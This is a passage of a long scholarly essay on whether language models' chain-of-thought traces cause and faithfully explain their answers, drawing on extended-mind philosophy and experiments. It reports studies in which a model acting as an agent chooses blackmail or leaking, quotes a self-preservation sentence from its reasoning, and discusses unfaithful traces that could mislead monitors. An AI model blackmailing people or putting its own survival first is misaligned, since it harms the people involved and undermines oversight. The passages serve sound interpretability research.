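The formulas assume that a swapped or edited trace affects the model in the same way as one it has just written. This can fail because the cached states computed for a pasted trace can carry details of the new question, and the formulas count that influence as part of the direct path. It can also fail because the model would almost never write a trace for 24 + 57 when asked for 29 + 57, so it may behave differently than usual when given one. The Twin Otto case avoids this second problem, since a notebook with one wrong address is not unusual.

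Macar and colleagues measured how much an inserted sentence's effect depends on its source. They used scenarios in which a model acting as an agent can blackmail someone or leak private information, and inserted sentences into its trace that might discourage this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. They wrote some by hand and took others from other models or from the same model's traces in other contexts. For comparison, they had the model write many candidate sentences at that point in the trace and used those that expressed the intended thought. The sentences from elsewhere had effects close to zero on average. Those the model wrote at that point had much larger effects, and for some kinds of sentence they eliminated the blackmail or leaking completely.

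The immediate effects differed less. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the plan in the subsequent text 64.7% of the time, compared with 67.4% for the model's own sentences. But handwritten sentences were more than twice as likely to have no visible effect (24.5% against 11.4%), and the model often ignored or soon overrode them.

A model may also write an idea again after researchers have removed it, so Macar and colleagues kept regenerating the text until the idea no longer came back. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail. Removing sentences that laid out a plan had a larger effect. The researchers would have missed most of this difference if they had deleted each sentence only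 once, because the model could have restored the plan a few lines later.

An edit that leaves the answer unchanged is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the trace. An edit that changes the answer is stronger evidence that it does. An odd sentence can easily confuse a model, but the model is unlikely to give the one answer that follows from that sentence unless it has used the sentence. The best interventions therefore have a predicted outcome, as in the case of Twin Otto's notebook.

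### The words or the extra passes

Researchers use filler tokens, such as dots, to separate the effect of a trace's words from the effect of the extra forward passes. Filler had not yet helped commercial models when Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, tested whether models of this kind could use it at all. They trained a small network of 34 million parameters to decide whether any three tuples of numbers in a list sum to zero in every position, modulo 10. On the hardest lists, the network did poorly when it answered immediately, but it reached 100% accuracy with dots before the answer. The dots can help because the network can add a different pair of tuples at each dot, then look for a third that brings the sum to zero.

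The network learned to use dots only when its training data also included traces that split the problem into separate pairs. Traces in which each step depended on an earlier result did not teach it to do so. Pfau and colleagues explain that this is a real limit on filler. A dot carries no result forward as a token, so filler helps with work that a network can do in parallel but not with long sequences of dependent steps. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves a strong version of this for deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. An idealised network needs a written trace about as long as the string, but the number of dots it would need grows faster than any power of the string's length.

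Several other large models besides DeepSeek V3 can now use filler without special training. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models by putting the numbers from 1 to 100 between the question and the answer. Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 45.8% to 57.0% on multi-step arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplication. Gemini 3 Flash gained 10.7 points on the arithmetic, but GLM-5 showed no significant improvement on either task. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 61.7% to 91.7% on the arithmetic, though this figure is less reliable because the researchers couldn't insert the filler into the model's reply themselves.

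The estimated contribution of a trace's content depends on whether the trace is compared with an immediate answer or with filler. Brauer and colleagues found that filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations from 31% to 61%. If written steps were to raise it to 95%, the trace would add 64 percentage points over an immediate answer, but its content would account for only 34 of them.

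Even this comparison needs care, because filler can affect answers in ways other than supplying extra passes. Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds of filler, and the kinds that hurt Qwen3-235B most when the prompt contained no worked examples helped it most when the prompt contained ten. Lists of animals or colours brought Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication close to zero, mainly because the model stopped answering in the required format. In one experiment, filler helped Qwen3-235B even though the researchers had prevented the filler positions from attending to the question. The model could not have worked on the question at those positions, so the benefit must have come from something else, such as a change in how the model distributed its attention.

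The presence of a trace can also affect accuracy when its content doesn't. Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B to reason about two questions in turn, with a penalty if the first piece of reasoning contained anything relevant to the second question. Deleting that first piece lowered accuracy on the second question from 96.5% to 94.4%, but replacing it with a single random token restored accuracy completely. The drop was therefore not evidence that the model used the content of the first piece. A good control would replace the trace with text of the same length and format that lacks the relevant content.

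### Wang's six conditions

In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) builds such controls into a general design and asks which of three things best explains why models do better when they reason at length: the content of the written text, the sequence of internal states, or the extra computation. Most experiments change all three at once. Asking a model to think step by step, for example, makes it write text, changes its internal states and adds forward passes.

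Wang's design has six conditions. The first is a baseline. In the second, researchers change the relevant content of the text, and the third is a control with equally long text that lacks that content. In the fourth, they change specific internal states, and the fifth is a control with a sham change that uses as much computation. The sixth only adds computation. If the relevant text helps and the control text doesn't, the content matters. If adding computation alone gives most of the benefit of the other conditions, computation is the better explanation. Wang also wants researchers to say beforehand which results would count against their preferred view.

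Wang's own experiments follow this logic more loosely. They compare three families of methods, rather than six fixed conditions, on Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 8B. The text family includes ordinary and structured scratchpads. The internal family mostly steers the network's vectors in chosen directions. The computation family includes voting over several answers and searching through alternatives. Wang picked the best method from each family, using matched amounts of compute, and compared their accuracy. The margins are the winner's lead over the runner-up, in percentage points.

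| Kind of task | Winning family | Margin on artificial tasks | Margin on a standard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Internal states | 2.4 | 1.9 (school mathematics) |
| Built to need the text | Text | 2.1 | 2.3 (questions over several documents) |
| Heavy on search | Computation | 3.2 | 3.4 (competition mathematics) |
| Mixed | None | 0.5 | 0.6 (programming) |

The same family did best for all three models on each of the first three kinds of task, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But the differences are small, and Wang's summary gives no margins of error.

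The text came out ahead partly because of how Wang designed the tasks. In the ordinary version of an arithmetic task, the model can keep track of the carries internally. In the version built to need the text, it has to write them out, and a checker inspects them. In the questions over several documents, a written plan controls what the model retrieves. A model that writes a faulty plan will do badly on these tasks, however good its internal states are. This shows that developers can make a model's success depend on its text, but it is very little evidence that models depend on their text when a task isn't designed to require it.

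Wang's design doesn't fully determine the result, since steering the internal states could have improved the written plans enough for the internal family to do better anyway. Internal states also remained important on these tasks. Removing a relevant internal signal lowered performance by about five points more than a sham removal did, compared with about nine on ordinary tasks.

The larger accuracy gain from steering internal states on ordinary tasks is also weak evidence that the model normally relies on those states, because steering might improve a model that relies on its text instead. A more relevant test damages either the text or the internal signal and keeps the other intact. On ordinary tasks, damaging the text left accuracy 4.9 to 5.6 points higher than damaging the signal did, but on tasks built to need the text, it left accuracy 1.4 to 1.9 points lower.

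This is reasonable evidence that internal states matter more than the text on ordinary tasks, but the two are not really alternatives. Text can affect the answer only through the internal states of later passes, so damaging those states may also stop the model from using the text. Similarly, blindfolding Otto would keep him from reaching the museum, but that wouldn't show that his notebook had no influence on him.

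### Changing a step without changing the word

In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) compared editing the text of a reasoning step with changing the internal states behind it. They gave two small models lists of facts about made-up names, then asked questions that required two to six lookups. For example, a question might ask who teaches Velt's neighbour. The model first writes "Step 1: Drono", naming the neighbour, and then looks up Drono's teacher.

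The researchers also ran the model on a version of the facts in which Velt's neighbour is Sarpo. At one layer of the network, they replaced the internal vectors at "Drono" in the original run with those at "Sarpo" from the second run, leaving the written word "Drono" unchanged. The original facts also included Sarpo's teacher, so a model that used the altered step would have a specific new answer to give. The researchers counted a step as load-bearing only if the model gave that answer, not if it merely became confused.

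For Qwen3-4B, 76.9% of the steps passed this test when the researchers changed the vectors at the eighth of 36 layers. Putting the same vectors at a random position produced the predicted answer 11.3% of the time, and changing them after the model had answered never produced it. To set an upper limit, the researchers changed the vectors of the original fact in the prompt and let the model write its whole trace again, which produced the predicted answer 83% of the time. The steps had nearly as much influence as the facts they came from. Changes at the twentieth layer or above had no effect, presumably because later passes use information from the step at lower layers.

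When the researchers edited the word in the text, the model gave the predicted answer 88.2% of the time. On matched cases, the text edit worked 11.4 percentage points more often than the internal change. Only the text edit worked in 111 cases, and only the internal change worked in 14. The gap was widest on the easiest questions, which required two lookups, at 20.2 points. It was 6.6 points on questions that required six.

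Editing the text seems the better test of whether the text influences the answer, while changing the model's internal state helps locate where in the network that influence occurs. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how far the stated steps carry the computation, because the model may simply reread the edited text. But rereading is one way the text influences the answer, which is what we want to test for. The internal change could equally understate the role of the stated steps, because it alters one layer and later passes can still get the original name from the layers below. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane themselves note that changes at very early layers come close to replacing the word.

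Both tests show that a trace's influence can vary greatly between similar models. Qwen3-4B's load-bearing share stayed between 75% and 79% regardless of the number of lookups. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B's share was 54.8% overall, and it fell from 68.4% with two lookups to 29.7% with six. That decline is less certain than the overall figure, because the researchers could use only runs with a correct answer in the right format, which were 120 of the smaller model's 250 attempts. Neither test shows how a model would behave on problems that don't require looking up one fact after another in a fixed format.

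## Whether causing the answer makes the text part of the reasoning

Changing a written step often changes a model's answer, so the text is sometimes a cause of the answer. The user's prompt and the electricity supply also cause the answer, but nobody calls the electricity part of the reasoning. Philosophers use "constitution" for the relation between a process and the things that make it up. Critics of Clark and Chalmers argue that the two philosophers inferred constitution from causation without justifying the inference.

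### The mathematician's pencil

Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, open with a joke. Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4? Clark's answer, they say, would be that "it was coupled to the mathematician". They call the mistake behind this answer the coupling-constitution fallacy, and their argument has four main steps:

1. Clark's conditions, such as constant availability and trust, describe how a person interacts with a notebook.
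2. Close interaction doesn't make one thing part of another. Nerve cells make a muscle contract, but they are not part of the muscle, and their release of chemical signals is not part of the contraction.
3. The nature of the thing itself must therefore decide, which calls for a theory of what makes a process cognitive.
4. Cognitive processes involve "non-derived content", meaning representations that don't get their meaning from social convention, as a stop sign does. The evidence suggests that such processes occur in the brain and do not extend into notebooks or pencils.

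The second step is right. An experiment that shows only that a trace affects the answer can't establish that the trace is part of the reasoning. But the example suggests that whether something counts as a part depends on which process we mean. The nerve signal is part of raising an arm, but not part of the muscle's contraction. Likewise, a written carry may be part of the longer process of adding 29 and 57, even though it is not part of the forward pass that takes it as input.

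The fourth step is hard to apply to a language model. The words in a trace get their ordinary meaning from human convention, which would rule them out. But nobody has established that a network's internal vectors have non-derived content either, so the same test might rule out the whole model. Convention also may not settle what a token means within the process. For example, the function that added ten to each Catalan number wrote 24 and used it as 14. Smart and colleagues suggest that readers who dislike calling a language model cognitive can call it computational, and ask whether a computational process extends beyond it. This avoids the dispute about content but leaves open whether the trace is part of the process.

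### Tools that thinking uses

Adams and Aizawa also worry that a loose criterion would count too many things as part of the mind, a problem philosophers call cognitive bloat. If availability, use and trust were enough, a rock that someone always carried and relied on would be part of that person's memory. A loose enough criterion would likewise make the tokeniser, the sampling software and the user part of a language model's reasoning.

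Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, defends embedded cognition, the view that thinking relies heavily on things outside the person but does not include them. For example, a man who wants to speak to his best friend, the only other person in the room, can find her by looking for signs of life, without comparing everything he sees with a detailed mental picture of her. On this view, the layout of the room saves him work but is not part of his thinking.

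Some people argue that a thinker's surroundings must be part of thinking because we can't fully understand thinking without them. Rupert replies that we also can't fully understand Germany's invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy in the 1920s, yet that economy was not part of the invasion. If the embedded and extended views explain the evidence equally well, he recommends the embedded one because it departs less from the usual way of studying the mind.

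On an embedded view of language models, the network does the reasoning and the trace is a tool. This view fits a model less well than it fits Otto, who goes on thinking when his notebook is shut. Mainen (2026), in *The Library Theorem*, points out that a model keeps no state from one step to the next except what is in its next input. If a model works through ten dependent steps, an explanation that mentions only the network leaves out the trace that connects them. Rupert could still describe the network as using its notes ten times. But the usual reason for preferring the embedded view is that there is a continuing thinker apart from the notes, and that reason is much weaker for a model.

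### Two robots that listen to each other

In Adams and Aizawa's muscle example, the influence runs one way. Several philosophers think that influence in both directions distinguishes being part of a process from merely causing it. Smart and colleagues cite Palermos among those who note that extended processes tend to form loops. *From mutual manipulation to cognitive extension* goes further, arguing that when things influence each other continuously, the causal relation between them can itself be a form of constitution.

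Froese, Gershenson and Rosenblueth (2013), in *The Dynamically Extended Mind*, tried to show this with a simulation of two simple robots that hear each other. Their argument uses a theorem that a system with only two smoothly changing variables cannot behave chaotically in isolation. If a robot's control network has only two such variables but becomes chaotic when the robot interacts with another non-chaotic system, the chaos must come from the interaction. They report that the coupled robots' networks had properties impossible for either network alone.

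They also propose a rule against bloat: a process belongs to a system only if it enables, and is enabled by, at least one other process in that system. A sound that drives the robot but doesn't respond to it is therefore only an input. By this rule, the user's question is an input to a model's reasoning, while the trace is part of it. The chaos also has a rough counterpart here, because the model can use the trace to solve problems too long for a single forward pass.

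However, the rule is still too broad. A user who replies to a model and reads its next message is also in a loop with it. More seriously, a trace can meet the rule without affecting the answer, because each sentence may shape the next one the model writes, which is enough for the model and the trace to influence each other. To test whether the trace is part of producing the answer, the rule must also require that the trace affect the answer.

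### Touching a worm, changing a carry

Carl Craver proposed such a test for biology, to determine which components belong to the mechanism behind a behaviour. It is called mutual manipulability. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, restate it for a component $X$ with an activity $\phi$, and a system $S$ with a behaviour $\psi$. The activity belongs to the mechanism if:

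- $X$ is part of $S$;
- some change to $\phi$ changes $\psi$;
- some change to $\psi$ changes $\phi$.

The test appeals to people on both sides of the dispute about extended minds because it doesn't require a definition of cognition. Krickel's *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists' Mutual Manipulability Criterion* describes how David Kaplan applied it to people copying a pattern of coloured blocks. They kept glancing back at the pattern instead of memorising it. The task changed their eye movements, and keeping their gaze fixed made them much slower, so the eye movements pass the test. Gravity fails the test because copying the pattern doesn't change gravity.

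Krickel thinks the test needs another condition, because the legs of someone looking for the exit from a maze would pass it. She proposes that a cognitive component must be "behavior unspecific", which roughly means not tied to one kind of behaviour. The software that appends tokens to a language model's text would pass the original test too, since asking a question sets it going and disabling it ruins the answer, but appending a token is hardly reasoning.

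Michael Baumgartner and several co-authors found a deeper problem with the third condition, which requires an intervention on the whole that affects the part only through the whole. Baumgartner and Casini (2025) explain in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* that this is impossible, because nobody can change a whole process without changing some of its parts. Suppose we replace the question 29 + 57 with 21 + 57. The addition as a whole changes, and the written carry changes from 1 to 0. But the carry changes because the model gets a different question, not because the addition as a whole acts on it.

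Craver and colleagues respond by revising the test. They now treat the behaviour as a path from an input to an output and look for what lies between them. Their example is a roundworm that backs away when someone touches its head. The table lists their tests for one of the worm's nerve cells, along with an adaptation of those tests to a written carry, which is not in their paper.

| Test | The worm's nerve cell | The written carry |
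|---|---|---|
| Start the process and observe the part | Touch the head: the cell fires and the worm backs away | Ask 29 + 57: the model writes a carry of 1 and answers 86 |
| Start the process and block the part | Disable the cell and touch the head: the worm doesn't back away normally | Ask 29 + 57 and change the 1 to a 0: the model answers 76 |
| Activate the part directly | Stimulate the cell: the worm backs away | Ask 21 + 57 and change the 0 to a 1: the model answers 88 instead of 78 |
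| Check that the activity matches | The cell's activity is similar in kind and strength throughout | The inserted carry is one that the model might write itself |

Some existing experiments come close to this design. When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane changed "Drono" to "Sarpo" in Qwen3-4B's written steps, the model usually gave the answer that followed from "Sarpo". The edit is a good match for the model's own writing, since the model would have written "Sarpo" if the facts had been different. This matters because Macar and colleagues found that a model often overrode sentences that it had not written at that point in its trace.

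A trace that fails one of these tests could still be part of the reasoning. Craver and colleagues point out that either kidney alone can regulate the concentration of the blood, so removing one may have no effect, although both belong to the mechanism. Similarly, if a trace states a result twice, removing one statement may not change the answer, even if both are part of the reasoning. Baumgartner and Casini object that the new test therefore can't identify what is not a part, which was half the purpose of the original test.

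They also argue that passing the tests isn't always enough. Suppose that with one style of prompt, the question determines the written step, but the model ignores the step. With two other styles, the model uses the step, but the prompt style determines what the step says. Researchers who ran each test with a different style could get a pass on every test, even though the question never affects the answer through the step. Baumgartner and Casini suggest keeping the background fixed, blocking the other routes from the question to the answer, and checking whether changing the question still changes the answer. For a trace, this comes close to measuring the indirect effect with a single style of prompt.

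Strictly applied, the new test would also exclude a model's weights from its reasoning. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the network transforms its input. They affect every answer, but no question changes them, so they are not on the path from question to answer. It is odd that the test would exclude the weights but count a written carry as part of the addition.

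In a similar case, Craver and colleagues count the bracket that holds a bicycle's pedal axle in place as part of the mechanism, even though pedalling does not alter the bracket. Baumgartner and Casini reply that if stable background conditions can count, gravity can too. We could restrict the parts to things inside the bicycle, but then we would have to decide beforehand where the system ends.

### Part of what?

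For a language model, there are at least three places to draw the boundary.

The narrowest system is the network, with its weights and layers. The trace is not part of it, because writing the trace does not change the network.

A wider system adds the cached states, including the vectors at the position of the written carry, which later passes attend to. The token itself is still outside the system, as the input from which the network computed those vectors. This boundary would suit someone who thinks that the reasoning happens in the internal states and that the words are a by-product.

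The widest definition of the reasoning covers the whole sampling loop, including the rule that selects each token and the growing sequence of tokens. The trace is certainly part of this loop, because each cycle starts from the sequence so far. But this makes the trace part of the reasoning by definition, even when it does nothing to help produce the answer.

Craver and colleagues hold that a mechanism is always a mechanism for some activity, and that its boundaries often differ from those of any object. This suggests a better starting point. We should first specify the activity, such as adding 29 and 57, and then find what carries the question's influence to the answer. A trace that doesn't affect the answer is then not part of the addition, even though it is part of the loop. This boundary seems the most defensible because experiments can locate it.

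### Seven matters of degree

In *Extended mind and artifactual autobiographical memory*, Heersmink replaces a sharp line with seven dimensions along which an object can be more or less integrated with its user. The ratings in the table apply these dimensions to a model's trace and are not Heersmink's own.

| Dimension | A trace while the model is answering |
|---|---|
| Intensity of information flow | Potentially high, since every pass can attend to earlier tokens |
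| Accessibility | High while the trace is in context |
| Durability of the relationship | Low, since it often ends with the answer |
| Trustworthiness of the information | Depends on the model and the problem |
| Ease of use | High, since reading the trace needs no separate action |
| How well the user understands the information | Hard to judge for a network |
| Personalisation | High, though models can continue one another's traces about as well |

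Heersmink also puts less weight on whether an object works like the brain than on whether it supplies something the brain lacks. Written tokens supply something a network lacks by fixing an intermediate result in a definite form.

The list is useful for comparing kinds of store, such as a scratchpad and a database, but it includes no rule for combining the seven ratings. A trace that doesn't affect the answer could also score well on most of them. Only the rating for information flow comes close to measuring whether the trace contributes, and even then, information could reach later passes without affecting the answer. Heersmink accepts that in some cases nobody can say whether an object is a part or merely a tool.

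### Who opens the notebook

Smart and colleagues also ask who starts the process, which they call the agency problem. In Digital Andy, the process begins and ends with the application that searches the database, so we could just as well call the language model part of the application's extended process. Otto, by contrast, opens his notebook because he wants to see an exhibition. Smart and colleagues allow that another person could look things up for Otto, if that person responded to his requests or anticipated his needs.

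They think newer systems can avoid the problem. In active retrieval, a model uses its token probabilities to estimate whether it can answer well from memory, and searches only if it can't. A scratchpad gives the model even more control, because the model's forward passes shape both the content of the trace and where it ends.

The agency problem still partly applies to the model, because the network cannot append its own tokens or start its next pass, and a developer can switch the scratchpad off or limit its length. But the sampling software does much less than Digital Andy's application, which decides what the model will read. The software only adds the token that the selection rule picks from the network's probabilities, so it is more like Otto's hand than a librarian. The agency problem applies in full only to steps that someone else inserts.

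A model that controls a store won't necessarily use it. Mainen gave GPT-4o mini tools for reading numbered pages and an index. When the pages contained random codes, the model typically found the right code after reading one page. Shuffling the index reduced its accuracy on 500 items from 94% to 58%, which is good evidence that it was using the index. But when the pages contained encyclopedia facts, it tended to skip them and answer from what it had learned in training.

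### Steps that never become words

Perhaps the trace is not external to the model. Otto's skin provides an obvious boundary, but a language model has no clear equivalent. Its tokens and cached states are both data in the computers that run it, and the same network produces and processes the trace. On this view, the trace is ordinary working memory, so counting it as part of the reasoning does not require extending the reasoning beyond the model.

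This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the trace is in the wrong place. But it doesn't answer Adams and Aizawa, because the nerve and muscle in their example are both inside the body. Something internal may also fail to contribute, and we can check this in models that reason without words.

In a method called Coconut, the network's final vector at a reasoning position becomes the next input directly, without a selection rule turning it into a token. A related method, CODI, trains a model to compress written reasoning into such vectors, which researchers call latent steps. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) used both methods with three networks of up to 4 billion parameters, set one of six latent steps to zero, and checked whether the answer changed. On school mathematics, it changed in roughly 10–20% of cases or more for several of the models. On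 common-sense questions, it usually changed in fewer than 10%, and most of the questions a model could solve were solvable after the first few steps. The stronger networks were less sensitive to losing a step.

The researchers also measured how much each step influenced later ones. In comparison models that wrote their reasoning out, each step mainly affected the next. Latent steps often had their largest effect on steps further along, skipping those in between. Written reasoning therefore fits the description of a step-by-step chain better than latent reasoning does, at least in these small models.

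*The Weight of Silence* tested a 14-billion-parameter model that used latent steps to choose chess moves. Reinforcement learning raised its share of legal moves from 48% to 61%. Replacing the latent vectors with a single fixed vector, or with random noise of similar size, made no detectable difference. Removing them hurt performance slightly. Only replacing them with exact zeros caused a collapse, to 9% legal moves after reinforcement learning and 1% before it. The paper concludes that the improvement was mostly in the model's weights, and that the model was not using the content of its latent steps.

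The collapse makes the results of Li, Bai and colleagues harder to interpret. A vector of zeros is unlike anything a model normally produces, so some of the answers may have changed only because the network handles zeros badly. Odd sentences in a written trace raise the same matching problem.

The chess result has limits too. It comes from one model, whose moves became legal more often but no stronger, and the task may not have required a series of dependent steps. But it is enough to show that a step can be entirely internal without its content having any noticeable effect. Clark and Chalmers argued that we shouldn't exclude something from thinking merely because it is outside the head, and by the same reasoning, being inside the network isn't enough to make a step part of the reasoning.

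### When mediation is enough

Someone who wants to know whether a trace is evidence about an answer may not need to decide what counts as part of the reasoning. If most of the question's effect on the answer passes through the trace, the trace helps explain the answer, whatever we call it. Craver and colleagues come close to this position when they write that constitutive relevance "amounts to a kind of causal mediation".

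We can test this argument with two cases that have the same mediation but differ in constitution. In the first, a model writes a trace and answers from it. In the second, another model reads the question and writes the same trace, and the first model answers from that. Suppose the same share of the question's effect on the answer passes through the trace in both cases. If we take the system to be the first model with its own scratchpad, the trace is a candidate part in the first case and an input in the second. A wrong number in line seven of the trace would still explain a wrong answer equally well in both cases.

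The difference matters if we want to judge the first model's arithmetic, because it made the mistake only in the first setup. But for that we only need to know which model wrote line seven, which is an ordinary causal fact.

When a trace repeats a result, changing every copy would test whether the result affects the answer, without any theory of what counts as a part. Repeated results may seem to be a harder case because deleting only one copy can wrongly suggest that the trace did nothing, just as removing one kidney can wrongly suggest that the kidneys do nothing.

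Whether the text is part of the reasoning or only a cause of the answer still matters for some purposes. An evaluator who reports what "the model" can do has to decide whether that includes the scratchpad, and a philosopher may want to know whether the network and its text form a single reasoner. For a particular answer, though, mediation seems to be enough to show that the trace mattered, but not that the trace is true.

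## Whether a text that does the work also says what the work was

If researchers change a step in a trace and the answer changes to match, they know that the trace helped produce the answer. They can learn how by reading the trace only if the model uses the words for what they mean to a reader. Otherwise, the trace might describe adding the units and carrying the one even though the model did something else.

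Clark and Chalmers didn't need to state this premise, because Otto obviously satisfies it. He reads "53rd Street" as anyone else would, so a friend who picked up his notebook could predict where he will go. Suppose Otto instead adds ten to every number he writes down and subtracts ten when he reads it. He writes "63rd Street" and walks to 53rd. He consults and trusts the notebook as much as before, but a friend who read it would expect him to go to 63rd.

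A language model learns to write from human text, so we have good reason to expect it to use words roughly as we do. But rewards for correct answers don't require it to keep doing so. Even a model that uses every word as we do may leave out something that influenced its answer.

### Tokens as state

Levy and colleagues distinguish the tokens in a trace from the text, by which they mean what an English speaker gets from reading those tokens. They say that the tokens are an important part of the process that leads to the answer, that people can sometimes read them as a series of steps leading logically to the answer, and that they are not a faithful explanation of the computation behind it. They propose that these three claims are compatible if we think of the tokens as the state of a computation.

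State is whatever a process has to keep to continue, like the position of the pieces in a game of chess. A player who takes over halfway through can carry on from the position, but many different games lead to the same position, so the board doesn't show how the pieces got there. Moving a piece will still change the rest of the game. Similarly, editing a trace can change a model's answer even if the trace doesn't show how the model reached it.

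On this view, people who treat a trace as an explanation tend to make two mistakes. The first is assuming that the trace is complete. The function that computes the Catalan numbers could work out two numbers on each call and write down only the second. The page would then read 1, 5, 42, which are all correct, but half of the results would be missing. Even the full list doesn't contain the formula. The second mistake is assuming that the text means the same thing to the model and the reader, which fails for the function that adds ten to every number. Levy and colleagues suggest that a sentence such as "I need to reconsider this approach" could similarly be a code for something else.

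Their third statement is too strong as a general claim. The experiments they cite show that traces are often incomplete or misleading, but not that every trace is. The Catalan functions show only that a process could use a private code. Levy and colleagues themselves say that training on so much human language may make models tend to use words in line with their ordinary meaning, since an elaborate code would go against that training or take extra computation, but they leave the question open.

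### Records that belong to other mazes

One way to study whether meaning matters is to train a network on traces that have nothing to do with the problem. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, did this with mazes on a 30 × 30 grid, where a program can check every step. They used A*, a standard search algorithm that always explores the most promising cell next. It ranks each cell $n$ by

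$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the cost of getting there from the start and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. The researchers had the algorithm write a line whenever it added a cell to its list of candidates or finished with one.

They then trained networks of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with its search record and its solution. Given a new maze, a network had to write a search record and then a path. For a second group of networks, the researchers shuffled the records so that each maze came with another maze's record, but kept the correct solutions. A third group saw only mazes and solutions. The table shows how often networks trained on mazes without loops found a valid path. The two middle columns show results for other kinds of maze without loops, and the caves have loops.

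| Training data | Familiar mazes | Kruskal's algorithm | Depth-first search | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | 6.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Correct records | 79.9% | 83.2% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| Shuffled records | 83.3% | 85.0% | 52.6% | 11.7% |

The networks trained on shuffled records never wrote a valid record for the maze they were solving, yet they did about as well as the others. They did much better when the training mazes had loops, scoring 89.1% to the others' 56.2% on familiar mazes and 95.4% to 62.1% on caves.

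A large gain in accuracy from writing a trace is therefore poor evidence that the meaning of the trace helped. These networks may have used the records as a private code, but they may well have learned to ignore the content and benefited from the extra forward passes, much as some models do with dots. Valmeekam and colleagues did not report editing the records to see whether the path changed, so the results don't show whether the content affected the path.

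Another of their results suggests that meaning did matter to some of the networks. When the researchers shuffled only some of the records, accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the shuffled share approached 100%. They conclude that a consistent pattern in the training data matters more than correct meaning. It is also plausible that a network trained on correct records learns to take its path from the record, one trained on shuffled records learns to ignore the record, and one trained on a mixture learns to do neither well. If so, the networks trained on correct records were using what they wrote.

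Those networks also sometimes found a valid path after an invalid record. On familiar mazes, 97.7% of the valid paths followed a fully valid record. In a separate experiment with less training data and harder mazes than any in training, the figure was 51.8%, and the researchers conclude that the network had learned the style of A* but not its mechanism. That conclusion seems harsh, because their checker rejects an entire record for one illegal operation. The hardest records are 4,000 to 4,500 tokens long, or about 850 operations at five tokens each. At that length, a pass rate of 51.8% would mean roughly one error in 1,300 operations if the errors were independent. A network that makes so few mistakes has learned a good deal about the algorithm, although its path evidently did not depend on every line of the record being right.

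More troublingly, reinforcement learning that rewards only answers can evidently make a trace less accurate, though it doesn't always do so. Valmeekam and colleagues rewarded networks only for valid paths, as developers of reasoning models often reward only correct answers. For the network trained on correct traces of mazes with loops, accuracy on familiar mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of valid paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For the network trained on mazes without loops, that share stayed high, ending at 98.2%.

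### What "aha" might mean

The same research group makes a broader argument in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025), a position paper presented at a major machine learning conference in 2026. They object to calling what models write before an answer "reasoning" or "thinking". Models learn from enormous amounts of human working, so their traces will look like human working whatever the tokens do, and rewarding a model for its answer doesn't check its steps. The researchers object to the idea that a user can read a trace to find out how the model reached its answer or whether to trust it, but they don't deny that traces improve answers or object to studying how.

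Besides the mazes, they cite their work on question answering with pretrained Llama and Qwen models. All the training examples had correct answers, but models trained on incorrect intermediate steps did better than those trained on correct ones. In a related study, training on long traces from DeepSeek-R1 produced the most accurate models, but people rated those traces the least interpretable.

Misreading a trace matters in practice. In another of their studies, seeing a trace or a summary of one made people more likely to accept an answer they could not check themselves, whether or not it was correct.

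As an alternative, Kambhampati and colleagues propose to treat a trace as an addition to the prompt that the model has learned to supply for itself. For a task $T$ and an added text $PA$, they write

$$P(\text{Sol}(\text{LLM}(T + PA), T)) > P(\text{Sol}(\text{LLM}(T), T))$$

where $\text{Sol}(y, T)$ means that $y$ solves the task. The added text makes a correct solution more likely and doesn't have to mean anything to a person. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Kambhampati compares this to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, where it barely matters what the words are. The proposal covers dots and shuffled records nicely. But a correctly written carry that the next step adds in also satisfies the inequality, so the proposal leaves open whether a trace works through its meaning.

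Kambhampati and colleagues particularly criticize the attention paid to the word "aha" in DeepSeek-R1's traces. A person says "aha" after a change of internal state, but they argue that a model has no such state, because its next forward pass differs from the previous one only by one extra token in its context. That doesn't follow, because the pass that produces "aha" may have detected a contradiction that earlier passes missed, and later passes can draw on its cached states. We would have to look inside the network to find out whether this happened.

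People who build these models disagree too. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would" and pointed to the published chain of thought behind a mathematical proof. But OpenAI had published a rewritten summary, which is weak evidence about the original tokens. Pavel Izmailov, who works at Anthropic and New York University, doubted that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to write faithful traces.

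### The case against traces as explanations

Barez and colleagues estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model. The share was higher in some fields where mistakes are dangerous, at 16 of 42 medical papers and 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems. They argue that a chain of thought can't support this use without further checks.

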